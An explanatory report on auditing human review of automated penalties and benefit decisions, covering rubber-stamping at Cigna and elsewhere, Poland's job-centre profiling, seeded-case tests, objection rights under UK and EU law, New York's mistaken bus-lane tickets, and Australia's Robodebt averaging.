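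Former Cigna employees told ProPublica that medical directors saw no patient records when they signed PxDx denials. In one of these denials, Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer then read his record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The second doctor's decision shows that a reviewer can consult the records and still get the case wrong.

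To test the reasons reviewers write, the auditor removes names, dates and amounts, then counts how many of the remaining texts are identical. Some repetition is harmless, since similar cases deserve similar reasons. Reasons that ignore what makes a case unusual are more worrying. If a driver writes that she had sold the car and the reviewer answers only that there are "no grounds for cancellation", the reviewer probably didn't read her letter.

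Day also said that some colleagues pasted in denial wording prepared by a nurse and then moved on, which people at the company called "click and close". Cigna replied that its doctors are not allowed to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation and that it expects thorough, independent reviews, according to a ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. These doctors were following a nurse's advice, but the wording test would work the same way for reviewers following a computer's. The test is becoming less useful, though, because a language model can write different reasons for every refusal without anybody having thought about the case.

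A signature is even weaker evidence of a review. In early 2011, Baltimore officials were trying to correct about 2,000 red-light camera citations that might carry a dead police officer's signature, according to WBAL-TV's *Dead Baltimore Officer 'Signed' Citations* (2011). Each citation included a sworn statement that an officer had reviewed the camera images. One, for a violation on 12 January, carried the signature of an officer who had died the previous September. A retired colleague of his who happened to know the driver recognised the name.

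The police blamed a computer glitch at the company that ran the cameras. They said that they did not approve citations in bulk, that only the drivers' copies were wrong, and that internal copies named the officer who had done the review. This may be true, and officers may have looked at the images, but the signatures prove that the system could print a sworn statement that the named person had never made. An auditor would ask for the internal copies and for logs of when each officer opened the images. Routinely comparing signatures with staff rotas and leave records would have found the fault months earlier, without relying on somebody to recognise a name.

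Adding reviewers doesn't help much if each relies on the others to look. Baltimore's speed-camera tickets were supposed to go through several layers of review. Daniel Doty, a lawyer, received one for a car that he said was standing at a red light with its brake lights on, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyer Plans Court Challenge to $40 Speeding Ticket*. If he was right, several checks failed to catch an error visible in the camera's images.

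### Comparing overrides with errors

Suppose a machine issues 1,000 penalties and the reviewer overrides 4. Whether that is suspicious depends on how often the machine is wrong. The auditor has to measure that separately, by checking a random sample of the penalties against independent evidence.

If the machine issues 1,000 penalties and errs in 5% of cases, about 50 of the penalties are wrong. A reviewer who caught 80% of the errors would override about 40 penalties. A reviewer who overrode only 4 would have caught at most about 8% of the errors, and fewer if some of the overrides were mistakes. But if the machine erred in only 0.3% of cases, there would be about 3 errors to find, and 4 overrides would be unremarkable.

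The auditor can learn more by comparing override rates between groups of cases. If penalties issued just after a speed limit changes are wrong far more often than the rest, an attentive reviewer should override a much larger share of them. A reviewer who overrides both groups at the same rate is probably not distinguishing between them.

A low override rate is hard to interpret when nobody has measured the errors, as Poland's job centres show. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, the centres used a computer program between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The program scored the answers to 24 questions and put about a third of people in the lowest profile, where most were in practice offered no help. Staff could change the result, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship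 through information technology*, cite ministry figures showing that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. About half of the staff had never changed a profile.

The figure of 0.58% is unlikely to mean that the program was nearly always right, because 44% of job centres told a government evaluation that profiling was useless in their daily work, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Staff mostly lacked time to consider the results, and they feared trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. Anyone who changed a profile had to write a justification, and the software showed a warning that it recorded all changes. The average interview in December 2014 took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions that the computer had not already filled in from its records.

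The ministry had promoted the program as an objective and standardised replacement for staff judgement. Its handbook allowed staff to change a profile if a person's attitude seemed to contradict the answers. But people who have to justify their decision only when they disagree with the computer have a good reason to agree with it.

The low override rate also concealed some human influence. Staff chose which of the listed answers best matched what a person had told them, so they could affect the score before the computer calculated it. The list of obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness, for example, so one staff member recorded "too much competition" for people with no address. A later article, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), describes such workarounds as one reason staff seldom overrode the program openly, even though they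 were critical of it.

An auditor who looked only at overrides would therefore conclude that these staff had almost no effect on the results. To find the workarounds, the auditor would have to sit in on interviews or compare what people said with what staff entered. In enforcement, too, an officer who doubts a machine may describe an incident differently to get the result they want, and this would not show up in the machine's error rate or the override rate.

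### Planting cases with known answers

An auditor can directly measure how often reviewers catch machine errors by mixing seeded cases into their normal work. To make them, the auditor takes closed cases whose correct answers are settled, replaces the personal details, and attaches a wrong machine output to some of them. A seeded speeding case might show a car whose number plate differs by one letter from the plate on the notice. In other seeded cases the machine should be right, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Reviewers and their managers should not know which cases are seeded.

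These test cases must never reach real people. If a reviewer approves a seeded penalty, the ordinary system will send it out unless something stops it, so the auditor needs several safeguards:

- Use invented people, with addresses and account numbers that the agency controls.
- Block the cases at the point where the system sends letters, takes payments or shares data with other agencies, and try out the block with one case before the test begins.
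- Check every day that the system has stopped every seeded case a reviewer approved.
- Remove the cases from the agency's statistics and from any data it uses to train a model.

Suppose the reviewer who overrode 4 of 1,000 cases now receives 60 seeded penalties that are wrong and catches 9 of them, or 15%. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a range from a small sample, gives a 95% interval of about 8% to 26%. Even at the top of that range, the reviewer would miss nearly three-quarters of the errors.

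If ten reviewers shared those 60 cases, the auditor could judge the office as a whole but not each reviewer. Each would see only six cases, and a reviewer who catches half of all errors would have about an 11% chance of catching no more than one of the six. An agency that wants to retrain or reassign individual reviewers needs far more than six cases for each.

Seeded cases can also overstate how often reviewers catch errors. The reviewer caught 15% of the seeded errors, which is above the 8% ceiling calculated from the override figures. With so few cases the difference could be chance, but the auditor may also have planted errors that were easier to see than the real ones. Basing the seeded cases on errors that earlier audits found would make them more realistic. Reviewers may also recognise a fake from an odd case number or a missing attachment, or warn one another that a test is under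 way.

Another problem is that seeding makes errors more common. If a machine normally errs in 0.3% of cases, adding 60 wrong ones to a queue of 1,000 raises the share of errors to about 6%. In visual search tasks such as luggage screening, people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. A reviewer who suddenly sees twenty times as many errors may become more alert, then relax when the test ends. Spreading the same 60 cases over 20,000 real ones would raise the share to only about 0.6%. The test would take longer, but its result would be closer to the reviewer's ordinary performance.

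Lijo's model suggests that checking less can be a reasonable response to rarer errors. Reviewers who weigh their time against the harm from a missed error should check less as the machine improves, and stop once its error rate is low enough. But they may check too little if they overestimate the machine's accuracy.

Lijo tested this danger on a single AI model, not on people. The model reviewed AI-drafted financial briefs, each containing nine figures. When its instructions understated the drafter's error rate by a factor of ten, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. With accurate information, it checked more figures as errors became more common, but it tended to check either almost all of them or almost none.

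Human reviewers may react differently, so nobody should use these percentages to predict how officials will behave. But the experiment is directly relevant to agencies that use one AI system to review another. They should run seeded tests on the AI reviewer too, and repeat them whenever its model or instructions change.

### Why many overrides prove nothing alone

A reviewer who overrides one penalty in ten at random will have a high override rate without being able to tell right penalties from wrong ones, so a high rate alone is not evidence of independent judgement. The auditor needs a measure that takes account of both correct and mistaken overrides.

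Let H be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and F the share of right outputs that the reviewer overrides. Sensitivity, written d′, is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(15%) is about −1.04 and z(2%) is about −2.05. In many spreadsheets it is called NORM.S.INV.

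A reviewer who overrides 10% of both wrong and right outputs has a sensitivity of zero. One who overrides 15% of the wrong outputs and 2% of the right ones has a sensitivity of −1.04 + 2.05, or about 1.0. The table shows the average results when several such reviewers check 1,000 penalties, 50 of which are wrong.

| Share of wrong and right penalties overridden | Total overrides | Wrongful penalties cancelled | Correct penalties cancelled | d′ |
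| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% and 10% | 100 | 5 | 95 | 0 |
| 15% and 2% | 26.5 | 7.5 | 19 | 1.0 |
| 50% and 15% | 167.5 | 25 | 142.5 | 1.0 |
| 80% and 2% | 59 | 40 | 19 | 2.9 |

The reviewer with no sensitivity overrides more decisions than the best reviewer and nearly triples the number of mistakes there would be without review. These overrides reduce wrongful penalties from 50 to 45 but let 95 real breaches go unpunished.

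Two of the reviewers have a sensitivity of 1.0, so they are equally good at telling wrongful penalties from correct ones, but one needs much less doubt to cancel a penalty and overrides about six times as many. The auditor should therefore report H and F as well as d′, so that the agency can decide whether removing the wrongful penalties justifies cancelling the correct ones. The cautious reviewer cancels 19 correct penalties to remove 7.5 wrongful ones, which is an improvement only if a wrongful penalty is at least about 2.5 times as bad as a missed violation. For the more lenient reviewer, it has to be 5.7 times as bad.

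The formula fails if a share is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. A common fix is to add half a case to the number of overrides and one case to the total. A reviewer who approves all 60 wrong and all 60 right test cases then has the same adjusted share for both, so d′ is zero. Small samples also make d′ uncertain. If F is 2% and the auditor knows only that H is between 8% and 26%, d′ could be from about 0.7 to 1.4.

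An agency should not set a quota for overrides. A reviewer who must change 5% of outputs can meet the quota by picking 50 of the 1,000 penalties at random, which on average cancels 2.5 wrongful penalties and 47.5 correct ones, or by taking €5 off 50 correct fines and leaving the wrongful ones in place. A maximum override rate is no better, because reviewers who catch more errors when the machine gets worse would be punished for exceeding it. If the agency wants a target, it should set one for the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch, and limit how many correct outputs they change.

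### Deciding the same case twice

Blind re-decision takes the most work because a second reviewer has to redo the whole job. But it uses real cases, so the errors are as common and as hard to spot as in ordinary work.

In the running example, the first reviewer approved 996 penalties, of which at least 46 were probably wrong. If a second reviewer re-decided 400 of the 996 without seeing the earlier answers, the sample would contain about 18 wrongful penalties, or 4.5%, with a 95% range of about 2.5% to 6.5%. The machine alone was wrong 5% of the time, which is within that range, so the test would show no sign that the first reviewer had made much difference. At ten minutes a case, it would take about 67 hours.

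The second reviewer will make mistakes too, so a disagreement doesn't prove the first was wrong. A third person should settle the disagreements without knowing who gave which answer, using new evidence where possible. That person should also examine some cases where the first two agreed, because both may have made the same mistake.

Having two people each decide some cases before seeing the machine's output is also useful. If careful officials disagree in 10% of these cases, the auditor can't reasonably expect a reviewer to be right 99% of the time. Frequent disagreement may mean the rule needs more judgement than the agency assumed, in which case perhaps a machine should not apply it at all.

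An agency with little money could examine every reviewer's records and spread a few seeded cases across the office. It could then reserve blind re-decision for the reviewers or types of case that look worst, plus a small random sample so that reviewers with good records are also checked. If a reviewer signs a denial every 1.2 seconds, the records are enough to show rubber-stamping, and the money would be better spent on finding out how many of the denials were wrong.

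### Remedies and the evidence for them

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's answer. This stops them from simply copying it and gives the auditor independent decisions. The child-protection staff who resisted wrong risk scores also had their own basis for an opinion, but this is only indirect evidence, because the study didn't vary whether they saw the score first. However, a reviewer can still enter a quick guess and then switch to the machine's answer.

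An agency can test the remedy on its own staff by randomly choosing half of the reviewers to decide first, giving both halves the same kinds of seeded case, and comparing H, F and d′ after a few months. If the new procedure raises H only because reviewers cancel more penalties of every kind, d′ will not rise.

Limiting workload addresses the most obvious cause of hurried reviews. If a proper review takes ten minutes and an official has six hours a day for reviews, the limit is 36 cases a day. When more arrive, the agency has to hold some penalties back or hire more people. Shorter reviews create work when they miss errors, so the limit may be less expensive than managers expect. Cutting 1,000 reviews from ten minutes to ten seconds saves about 164 hours. If that also reduces the number of errors caught from 40 to 4, the agency saves about four and a half hours for each additional wrongful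 penalty. The shorter reviews waste time overall if correcting a wrongful penalty takes the agency and the person penalised longer than that between them.

This calculation assumes that reviewers with more time would catch more errors. The Polish case makes that plausible, since staff gave lack of time as their main reason for not reconsidering the computer's results. But nobody there tested this by giving some staff fewer cases. Extra time will also achieve little if reviewers have no independent evidence to read.

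Reviewers may also do better if they don't have to check everything. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked people with expertise in psychology or computer science to oversee an AI that graded student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about looking for the AI's known weaknesses and concentrating on borderline cases. They also wanted to understand better what they were responsible for and how the AI reached its results.

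The workshops explored what reviewers want, but did not test whether a new design helped them catch more errors. Still, an enforcement agency could sensibly send its reviewers the cases near a threshold and those in which somebody has offered an explanation. If reviewers look at 10% of the penalties, the agency must acknowledge that the other 90% are fully automated decisions, and it needs legal permission and safeguards for them.

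Giving reviewers the machine's true error rate takes little effort, and Lijo's experiment suggests that a false rate can impair review, at least when the reviewer is an AI. The rate should be specific to the type of case under review, because an average of 1% may conceal a group in which a fifth of the penalties are wrong. The agency should also remove incentives to agree with the machine. The Polish software required reviewers to give a reason only when they changed the machine's result, so a fairer version would require a brief reason for either choice or for neither.

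If these changes don't work, the agency should consider ending the review. Lijo's model gives a rough test of when checking is worth the time. Let κ again be the average time needed to find an error, R the time needed to correct it, and c the time lost if it gets through. Checking pays when the machine's error rate is above

κ / (c − R)

With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, the break-even rate is about 0.85%. To be 95% confident that the machine's error rate is below that, the agency would need to check 352 random cases and find no errors. The formula counts only minutes, so an agency should use a much larger c for a penalty that could take away somebody's home or job. The formula also works only if the reviewer can eventually find the error, which they can't do if the necessary evidence is missing from the file.

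A review can also be useless when the machine is often wrong but reviewers can't tell which outputs are wrong. Ending the review would leave the machine's errors in place, so the agency also has to fix the machine or return the cases to officials who decide them from the beginning. Gaube and colleagues, like Green, warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control.

If the machine is accurate enough and the law permits full automation, the agency can move the staff to work that gives them information the machine doesn't have, such as reading drivers' explanations. It should then take the official's signature off the penalty notice and tell people that a machine made the decision.

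## Handling objections and correcting errors in bulk

An objection can supply facts the machine never had, but only if the person fined knows how to make one. Alameda Post's *AC Transit AI Cameras Issue Tickets Mistakenly* reports that a man in Alameda, California, called the city twice about mistaken bus-stop tickets and got no answer. He hadn't realised that the tickets came from the bus operator, AC Transit.

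### What a person needs to object

To contest a machine's decision, a person needs notice, the facts and the rule behind the decision, enough time to reply, and a human reviewer with the power to change the result. The agency should suspend the penalty until the reviewer has decided.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms that restrict somebody's content or account must already send one such notice, called a statement of reasons. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), it must state the restriction, the facts, whether the platform used automated means, the legal or contractual ground and why it applies, and how to seek redress. An enforcement agency could adapt this list, as in this invented speeding notice.

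| The notice should state | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Who decided what | The city transport department has fined you €100. |
| The facts | A camera on Mill Road measured your car at 61 km/h at 14:05 on 12 May. Photographs are enclosed. |
| The rule | The limit is 50 km/h under section 8 of the Traffic Act. We fine drivers measured above 53. |
| The machine's part | A computer issued this fine. Nobody has looked at your case. |
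| What would have changed the result | We would not have fined you at 53 or below, or if you had sold the car before 12 May. |
| How to object | Write to the address below within 30 days of receiving this letter. You do not have to pay until we reply. |

Notices also need to go out quickly. If letters take two weeks, someone who parks every weekday in a space that the system wrongly treats as illegal will have ten tickets before learning of the first.

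Suspending the penalty matters because people who expect to win may still pay if the fine grows while they wait. The usual argument against it is that some people will object just to delay payment. For a small fine, a few weeks' delay costs the agency very little. Suspending a benefit cut means paying money the agency may later have to recover, but somebody could lose their home if the agency stops the payments by mistake. The case for an exception is stronger when delay would endanger others, for example by letting a reckless driver keep a licence.

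*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) suggests that automating a decision may be wrong if decision-makers can't give people enough support to contest it. An agency can check whether its support is adequate before launch by showing a draft notice of a fine to a few people who don't know the system and asking them what evidence would overturn it. The notice isn't ready if they can't answer.

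### The four UK safeguards

Since 5 February 2026, organisations in the UK have had to provide four safeguards when they let a machine alone take a significant decision using someone's personal data. Under Article 22C, introduced by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, they must give the person information about the decision and enable that person to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the rules do not apply retroactively.

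The regulator's draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (ICO, 2026), requires the information to explain the person's own result, so a general privacy notice isn't enough. Under the guidance, the reviewer needs suitable training, authority to change the decision and access to the original data, and should consider any new evidence the person sends. The organisation has to respond within a month, or within three if the request is complex or the person has made several. Spot checks don't count as human intervention, because the person affected must be able to start the review.

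Article 22C does not mention suspending the penalty. If a fine rises after 28 days and the agency has a month or more to respond, a driver may owe the higher amount before anybody reads the objection. Other laws may suspend particular penalties, and ministers can add safeguards by regulation, but an agency could itself pause the 28-day period.

Police and other law enforcement bodies have a parallel set of rules with a wide exemption. They need not provide the four safeguards when withholding them is required for reasons such as avoiding harm to a criminal investigation, as long as a human meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. This makes sense if a notice would tip off a suspect. But a person who doesn't know about the reconsideration can't submit evidence for it, so it is a poor substitute for an objection.

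### What counts as an explanation in the EU

The GDPR also gives people a right to contest the solely automated decisions it permits, but contains little detail on how this should work. In a case about a €10-a-month phone contract, the EU Court of Justice clarified what people can expect to be told about such decisions. An Austrian operator refused the contract because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit standing too weak, according to the Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

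Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it gave certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it supplied suggested that her credit was very good, but the actual assessment had gone against her. A court-appointed expert thought she should get the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

The court held (judgment available from BAILII) that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough. The court suggested it might be sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

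That approach suits a fixed threshold. Fresno could have told a household that its meter recorded 340 gallons in an hour and that it would have received no notice for using less than 300. A family that had been filling a pool would then have known what to explain. But such an explanation is based on the rule as the agency applied it. A driver who is told that there would have been no ticket ten metres further along the street won't learn from this that the agency's map is wrong, so the notice also needs to cite the legal provision and the facts.

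The Austrian customer's experience also shows that an explanation can be clear but false. Most people can't check an explanation against the system's logs, so an auditor should do this for a sample of notices.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret excused it from disclosing more. The court held that a company that claims this must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law can't bar access in every case that involves a trade secret. An agency that buys its system should therefore make sure the contract lets it explain decisions and produce the information behind them.

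Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a human took part. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, people significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems can ask the organisation using the system to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This could help people whose penalties an official signed, but not people fined by software that only follows written rules, because the act doesn't cover such software.

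Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the amendments passed in July did not expressly change that date. But they postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, as the text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that in practice the right takes effect on the later date. For systems already in use by then, public authorities may have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly.

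### What objections reveal about errors

Suppose an agency issues 1,000 wrongful fines, 100 of the people fined object, and the agency cancels 90 of those fines. The reversal rate, the share of objections that succeed, is 90%, but the agency has cancelled only 9% of the wrongful fines.

If an agency issues 100,000 fines, 1,000 of them wrongful, and only 100 of the people wrongly fined object, its error rate is 1%. If only 100 of the fines are wrongful and everyone wrongly fined objects, the error rate is 0.1%. The agency would see the same number of objections and the same reversal rate in both cases, so it cannot use those figures to tell which error rate it has.

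The missing number is the share of wrongly fined people who object. If no correct fines are cancelled, then

wrongful fines = cancelled fines / (c × s)

where c is the share of wrongly fined people who object and s is the share of their objections that succeed. With 90 cancellations and s at 90%, the formula gives 1,000 wrongful fines if c is 10%, and 100 if c is 100%.

An agency can estimate c, the share of wrongly fined people who object, by auditing a random sample of all the fines it issued, including any it later cancelled. Suppose it does this after the deadline for objections and finds 40 wrongful fines, only 4 of which drew an objection. That puts c at about 10%, with a 95% range of roughly 4% to 23%. Even this rough estimate would keep a manager from assuming that fines were right because nobody objected to them.

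Objections can also rise without any change in the error rate. A simpler form will bring in more, and some people object because they dislike the policy, as many callers in Fresno did. An agency that rewards managers for reducing objections gives them a reason to make the form harder to find.

A failed objection doesn't prove that a fine was correct either. ABC7 New York's *7 On Your Side helps Army veteran with mistaken vehicle identification* (2026) reports that an army veteran living in upstate New York was accused of speeding in Brooklyn. She appealed and sent proof that it wasn't her, but lost, and then asked a television station for help. In the invented example, the ten people who objected and lost were all innocent too.

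Objections are most useful for finding the causes of errors. The ICO's draft advises organisations to analyse the outcomes of reviews, because frequent changes to decisions may point to a fault in the system. Staff should record why they cancelled each fine and ask whether the same thing could have happened to anyone else. Five successful objections from one street in a week should prompt an immediate check, even if the overall reversal rate is low.

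### People as unpaid quality controllers

Riikka Koulu, a legal scholar at the University of Helsinki, and her colleague Esko read all the statements submitted while Finland was drafting its general law on automated decisions. They found the citizen's point of view conspicuously absent, according to the University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers*. In most statements, the writers took the authorities' perspective and did not expect citizens to understand the technology. Yet the system relies on citizens to notice wrong decisions and complain about them.

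The study examined what people said about a bill, so it can't show how many wrongful decisions go unchallenged in Finland. The law also requires authorities to name someone to monitor errors, but Parliament removed the planned outside evaluation of deployment decisions. That leaves more of the error-finding to the people who receive wrongful decisions.

Many of those people will struggle to do it. Someone who doesn't understand how a decision was made can't easily tell that it is wrong, and people tend to assume that computers are correct. The researchers also warn that the problem may not disappear as younger people replace older ones. A young person may be good with a phone and still not know how to deal with a public authority. People who are ill or have recently moved may never see the notice.

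Even capable people have good reason not to contest small fines. If an objection takes three hours and a person values their time at €20 an hour, contesting a €50 fine costs more than paying it. An error that wrongly fines 10,000 people €50 each may therefore attract few objections, although it costs them €500,000 in total. Better notices and simpler forms will help, but an agency that discovers such an error has to correct it also for people who never objected.

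### New York's mistaken bus-lane tickets

New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) puts cameras on its buses to catch vehicles that block bus lanes and stops. The system wrongly ticketed about 3,800 vehicles on two routes, the M79 in Manhattan and the Bx35 in the Bronx, according to MTA figures in NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations*. More than 870 of those vehicles had parked legally.

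There were two faults. The M79's bus lane has gaps where drivers may park at certain times, and nobody had programmed the system to recognise them. Both routes were also still in a warning phase, when even drivers who had blocked a bus lane should not have been fined. According to Mass Transit's *MTA launches more Automated Camera Enforcement systems on bus routes* (2024), new routes normally get 60 days of warning letters before tickets begin.

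The faults came to light after George Han, a dermatologist, and other drivers complained publicly. Han received three tickets in one day for parking legally on East 79th Street and eventually had about ten. OPB's *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers* (2025) reports that the camera company, Hayden AI, blamed "a configuration issue" and said the problem had nothing to do with the AI. The company may be right, but Han got the tickets either way, and an agency is equally responsible for errors in its maps and in its AI models.

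The MTA says a city employee reviews each violation for accuracy before the ticket goes out. The city's transport department, which employs the reviewers, wouldn't say how many it had or how they had failed to notice that hundreds of ticketed cars were legally parked. The city's red-light, speed and bus-lane cameras together issue more than 40,000 violations a day. At one minute each, checking them would take about 670 hours a day, or the work of some 95 people.

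Haste can't be the whole explanation, because a reviewer would have needed different information to catch each fault. One driver, Johnatan Cuji, said the photograph on his ticket clearly showed that he was outside the bus lane, so a careful reviewer with a correct map could have spotted that error. But a photograph couldn't show that a route was still in its warning phase, so to catch that error the reviewer needed a list of the dates when ticketing was due to start.

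The MTA said it had reversed all 3,800 tickets, was refunding any payments and had corrected the software. This was the right response, even though about 2,900 of the drivers may have blocked a bus lane. The authority had promised a warning first, and its own system had started too early, so keeping their money would have been unfair.

### Correcting every case with the same cause

Cancelling tickets one at a time can leave the cause of the error in place. In 2026 a disabled man in western New York State received more than a dozen New York City citations because the plate number on them belonged to a city bus. The city admitted he should not have been ticketed, according to the Post-Journal's *County resident given citations for license plate* (2026). He can expect more citations until somebody corrects how the system matches that plate to an owner.

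Once an agency finds an error that could have affected other people, it should correct all the cases together. The New York tickets show what each step involves.

1. **Stop the rule.** The responsible official switches off the faulty part and also halts reminders, late charges and debt collection for tickets already issued. In New York this meant stopping tickets on the two routes, while the others could continue if a quick check showed that their maps and start dates were right.

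2. **Find every case with the same cause.** Staff search the log by cause, not by who complained. New York needed two searches, one for tickets issued during a warning phase and another for tickets in legal parking spaces. The second should have covered every route with gaps in its bus lane, and dates after the warning phase too. Staff should then check some cases just outside the search, in case they drew the boundary too tightly.

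3. **Reverse the decisions without waiting for applications.** If only a tenth of the people affected would apply, an agency that waits for them leaves nine-tenths of the wrongful fines in place. The reversal must include people who paid, missed the deadline or lost an appeal. If the law makes old decisions hard to reopen, the agency should ask for the power to do so.

4. **Refund the money.** The agency sends it back by the original payment method where possible. It keeps trying to trace people who have moved, because an uncashed cheque hasn't repaid anybody.

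5. **Undo the knock-on effects.** These can include late fees, debts passed to collectors, licence points and records sent to other agencies. New York's bus tickets don't affect driving records or insurance, so there were no points to remove. But the fines rise from $50 to $250 for repeat violations, so a wrongful ticket could make a later, correct one more expensive. If a driver paid $50 for a wrongful first ticket and $100 for a correct second one that should have cost $50, the city owes $100, not $50.

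6. **Tell everyone affected.** The letter explains the mistake, lists what the agency has reversed and gives a contact for other losses. People who never paid need it as well, since they may still think they owe money. The agency should also publish the number of cases and the cause.

7. **Repair the fault and the check that missed it.** Correcting New York's map and start dates dealt with the software. Reviewers also needed both pieces of information on their screens, or the next wrong map could get past them in the same way.

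8. **Retest before restarting.** Staff run the old cases through the corrected system. In New York, the legally parked cars should have produced nothing, and real violations during the warning phase should have produced only warning letters. The test also needs some violations that do deserve tickets, because a system that had stopped issuing tickets altogether would pass without them. These cases then stay in the permanent test set.

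Sometimes staff can't tell from the log which fines were wrong. Suppose 5,000 tickets of $50 each might be affected, 3,800 of them are wrong, and checking each one takes 15 minutes of staff time at $50 an hour. Checking them all would cost $62,500. Cancelling them all would lose $60,000 from the 1,200 correct tickets, and nobody would have to wait for a check. For small fines, cancelling the whole group is often better. For serious offences, the agency should suspend every penalty in the group and have people decide the cases again, starting with those where the penalty is doing the most harm.

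## Who answers for a wrongful decision

New York's transport authority reversed its mistaken bus tickets and refunded the money, but a refund doesn't settle who should answer for the mistake. People who ask that may want the decision annulled, their losses repaid, somebody disciplined or prosecuted, or a public explanation of what an institution did. They often get one without the others because each depends on different people.

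| | Annulling the decision | Repaying the loss | Discipline or prosecution | Public explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency | Must withdraw it if a court or tribunal finds it unlawful | Usually pays | Rare, though some regulators can fine public bodies | Owes one to parliament, auditors and the public |
| Responsible official | Can order the agency to withdraw it | Rarely pays personally | Possible for negligence or dishonesty | Has to appear if an inquiry calls |
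| Author or tuner | Can correct the rule or setting, but not the decisions | Almost never pays | Possible, but individual fault is hard to prove | Seldom gives one |
| Reviewer | Can cancel single cases | Almost never pays | The easiest target, with a name on the file | Seldom gives one |
| Vendor | Has no power to | May owe the agency money under the contract, but is hard for the person penalised to sue | Can lose the contract | Gives one only if the contract or an inquiry requires it |

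In general, it is easy to hold the agency responsible for a wrongful decision but hard to hold the people who wrote the rule or chose its settings responsible, even though they may have had the most influence on the result. The details vary by country, and Finland goes further than most by holding officials criminally liable for acts in office. Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best case to study because courts, a royal commission, a disciplinary taskforce and an anti-corruption body have all examined it.

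### How averaging invents a debt

Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019. It compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported to Australia's welfare agency with those their employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year. The system divided the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period and treated the result as the person's real income.

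Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. (These figures are invented and simpler than the real rules.) A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the remaining 13 fortnights and claims the full benefit. Her earnings for the year are $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

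| In the 13 fortnights on benefit | What happened | What averaging assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $75 |
| Benefit due in total | $6,500 | $975 |

She received $6,500 and was entitled to all of it. The averaged figures would entitle her to only $975, so the system would claim a debt of $5,525. Robodebt also charged a 10% penalty, which would raise the debt to about $6,078.

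The same thing can happen to someone who claims all year and works irregularly. A casual worker who alternates between earning $1,600 one fortnight and nothing the next is due no benefit in the first and $500 in the second, or $6,500 over a year. Averaging gives an income of $800 and a benefit of $175 every fortnight, or $4,550 over the year. The worker therefore appears to owe $1,950, despite having reported every dollar correctly.

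Averaging is reliable only for people who earn about the same amount every fortnight, and many people on benefits don't. Deanna Amato, whose court case helped end the scheme, had worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student payment. She told the royal commission it was "really obvious" that the system had averaged her income over the whole year, according to The Conversation. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who had warned about the method in 2017, remembers thinking "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter.

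### Taking the officials out

The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had already been comparing the two sets of records for years before Robodebt, and picked out about 20,000 of the most suspicious files annually. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the person and, if that didn't explain the difference, asked the employer for details of each payment. The royal commission's overview, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length, describes how the new scheme dropped these steps. A mismatch, previously a reason to investigate, became enough to raise a debt unless the person could disprove it.

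From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files it had previously reviewed in a year. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Some debts went back five years or more, although the department's website had told people to keep their payslips for six months.

The department's 2015 pilots had also warned it that many people would not reply, since only about 40% made contact. Some of the rest had moved, and others thought their dealings with the agency were long over. The system averaged the income of people who did not reply. It did the same to some who honestly confirmed that their annual figure was right, because they were not warned that it would be spread over the year. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had been through the online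 system.

Traficom also goes ahead with its €1,000 surcharge when it gets no reply, but by then a police or customs officer has seen the car on the road. Robodebt had no comparable evidence that anyone had been overpaid.

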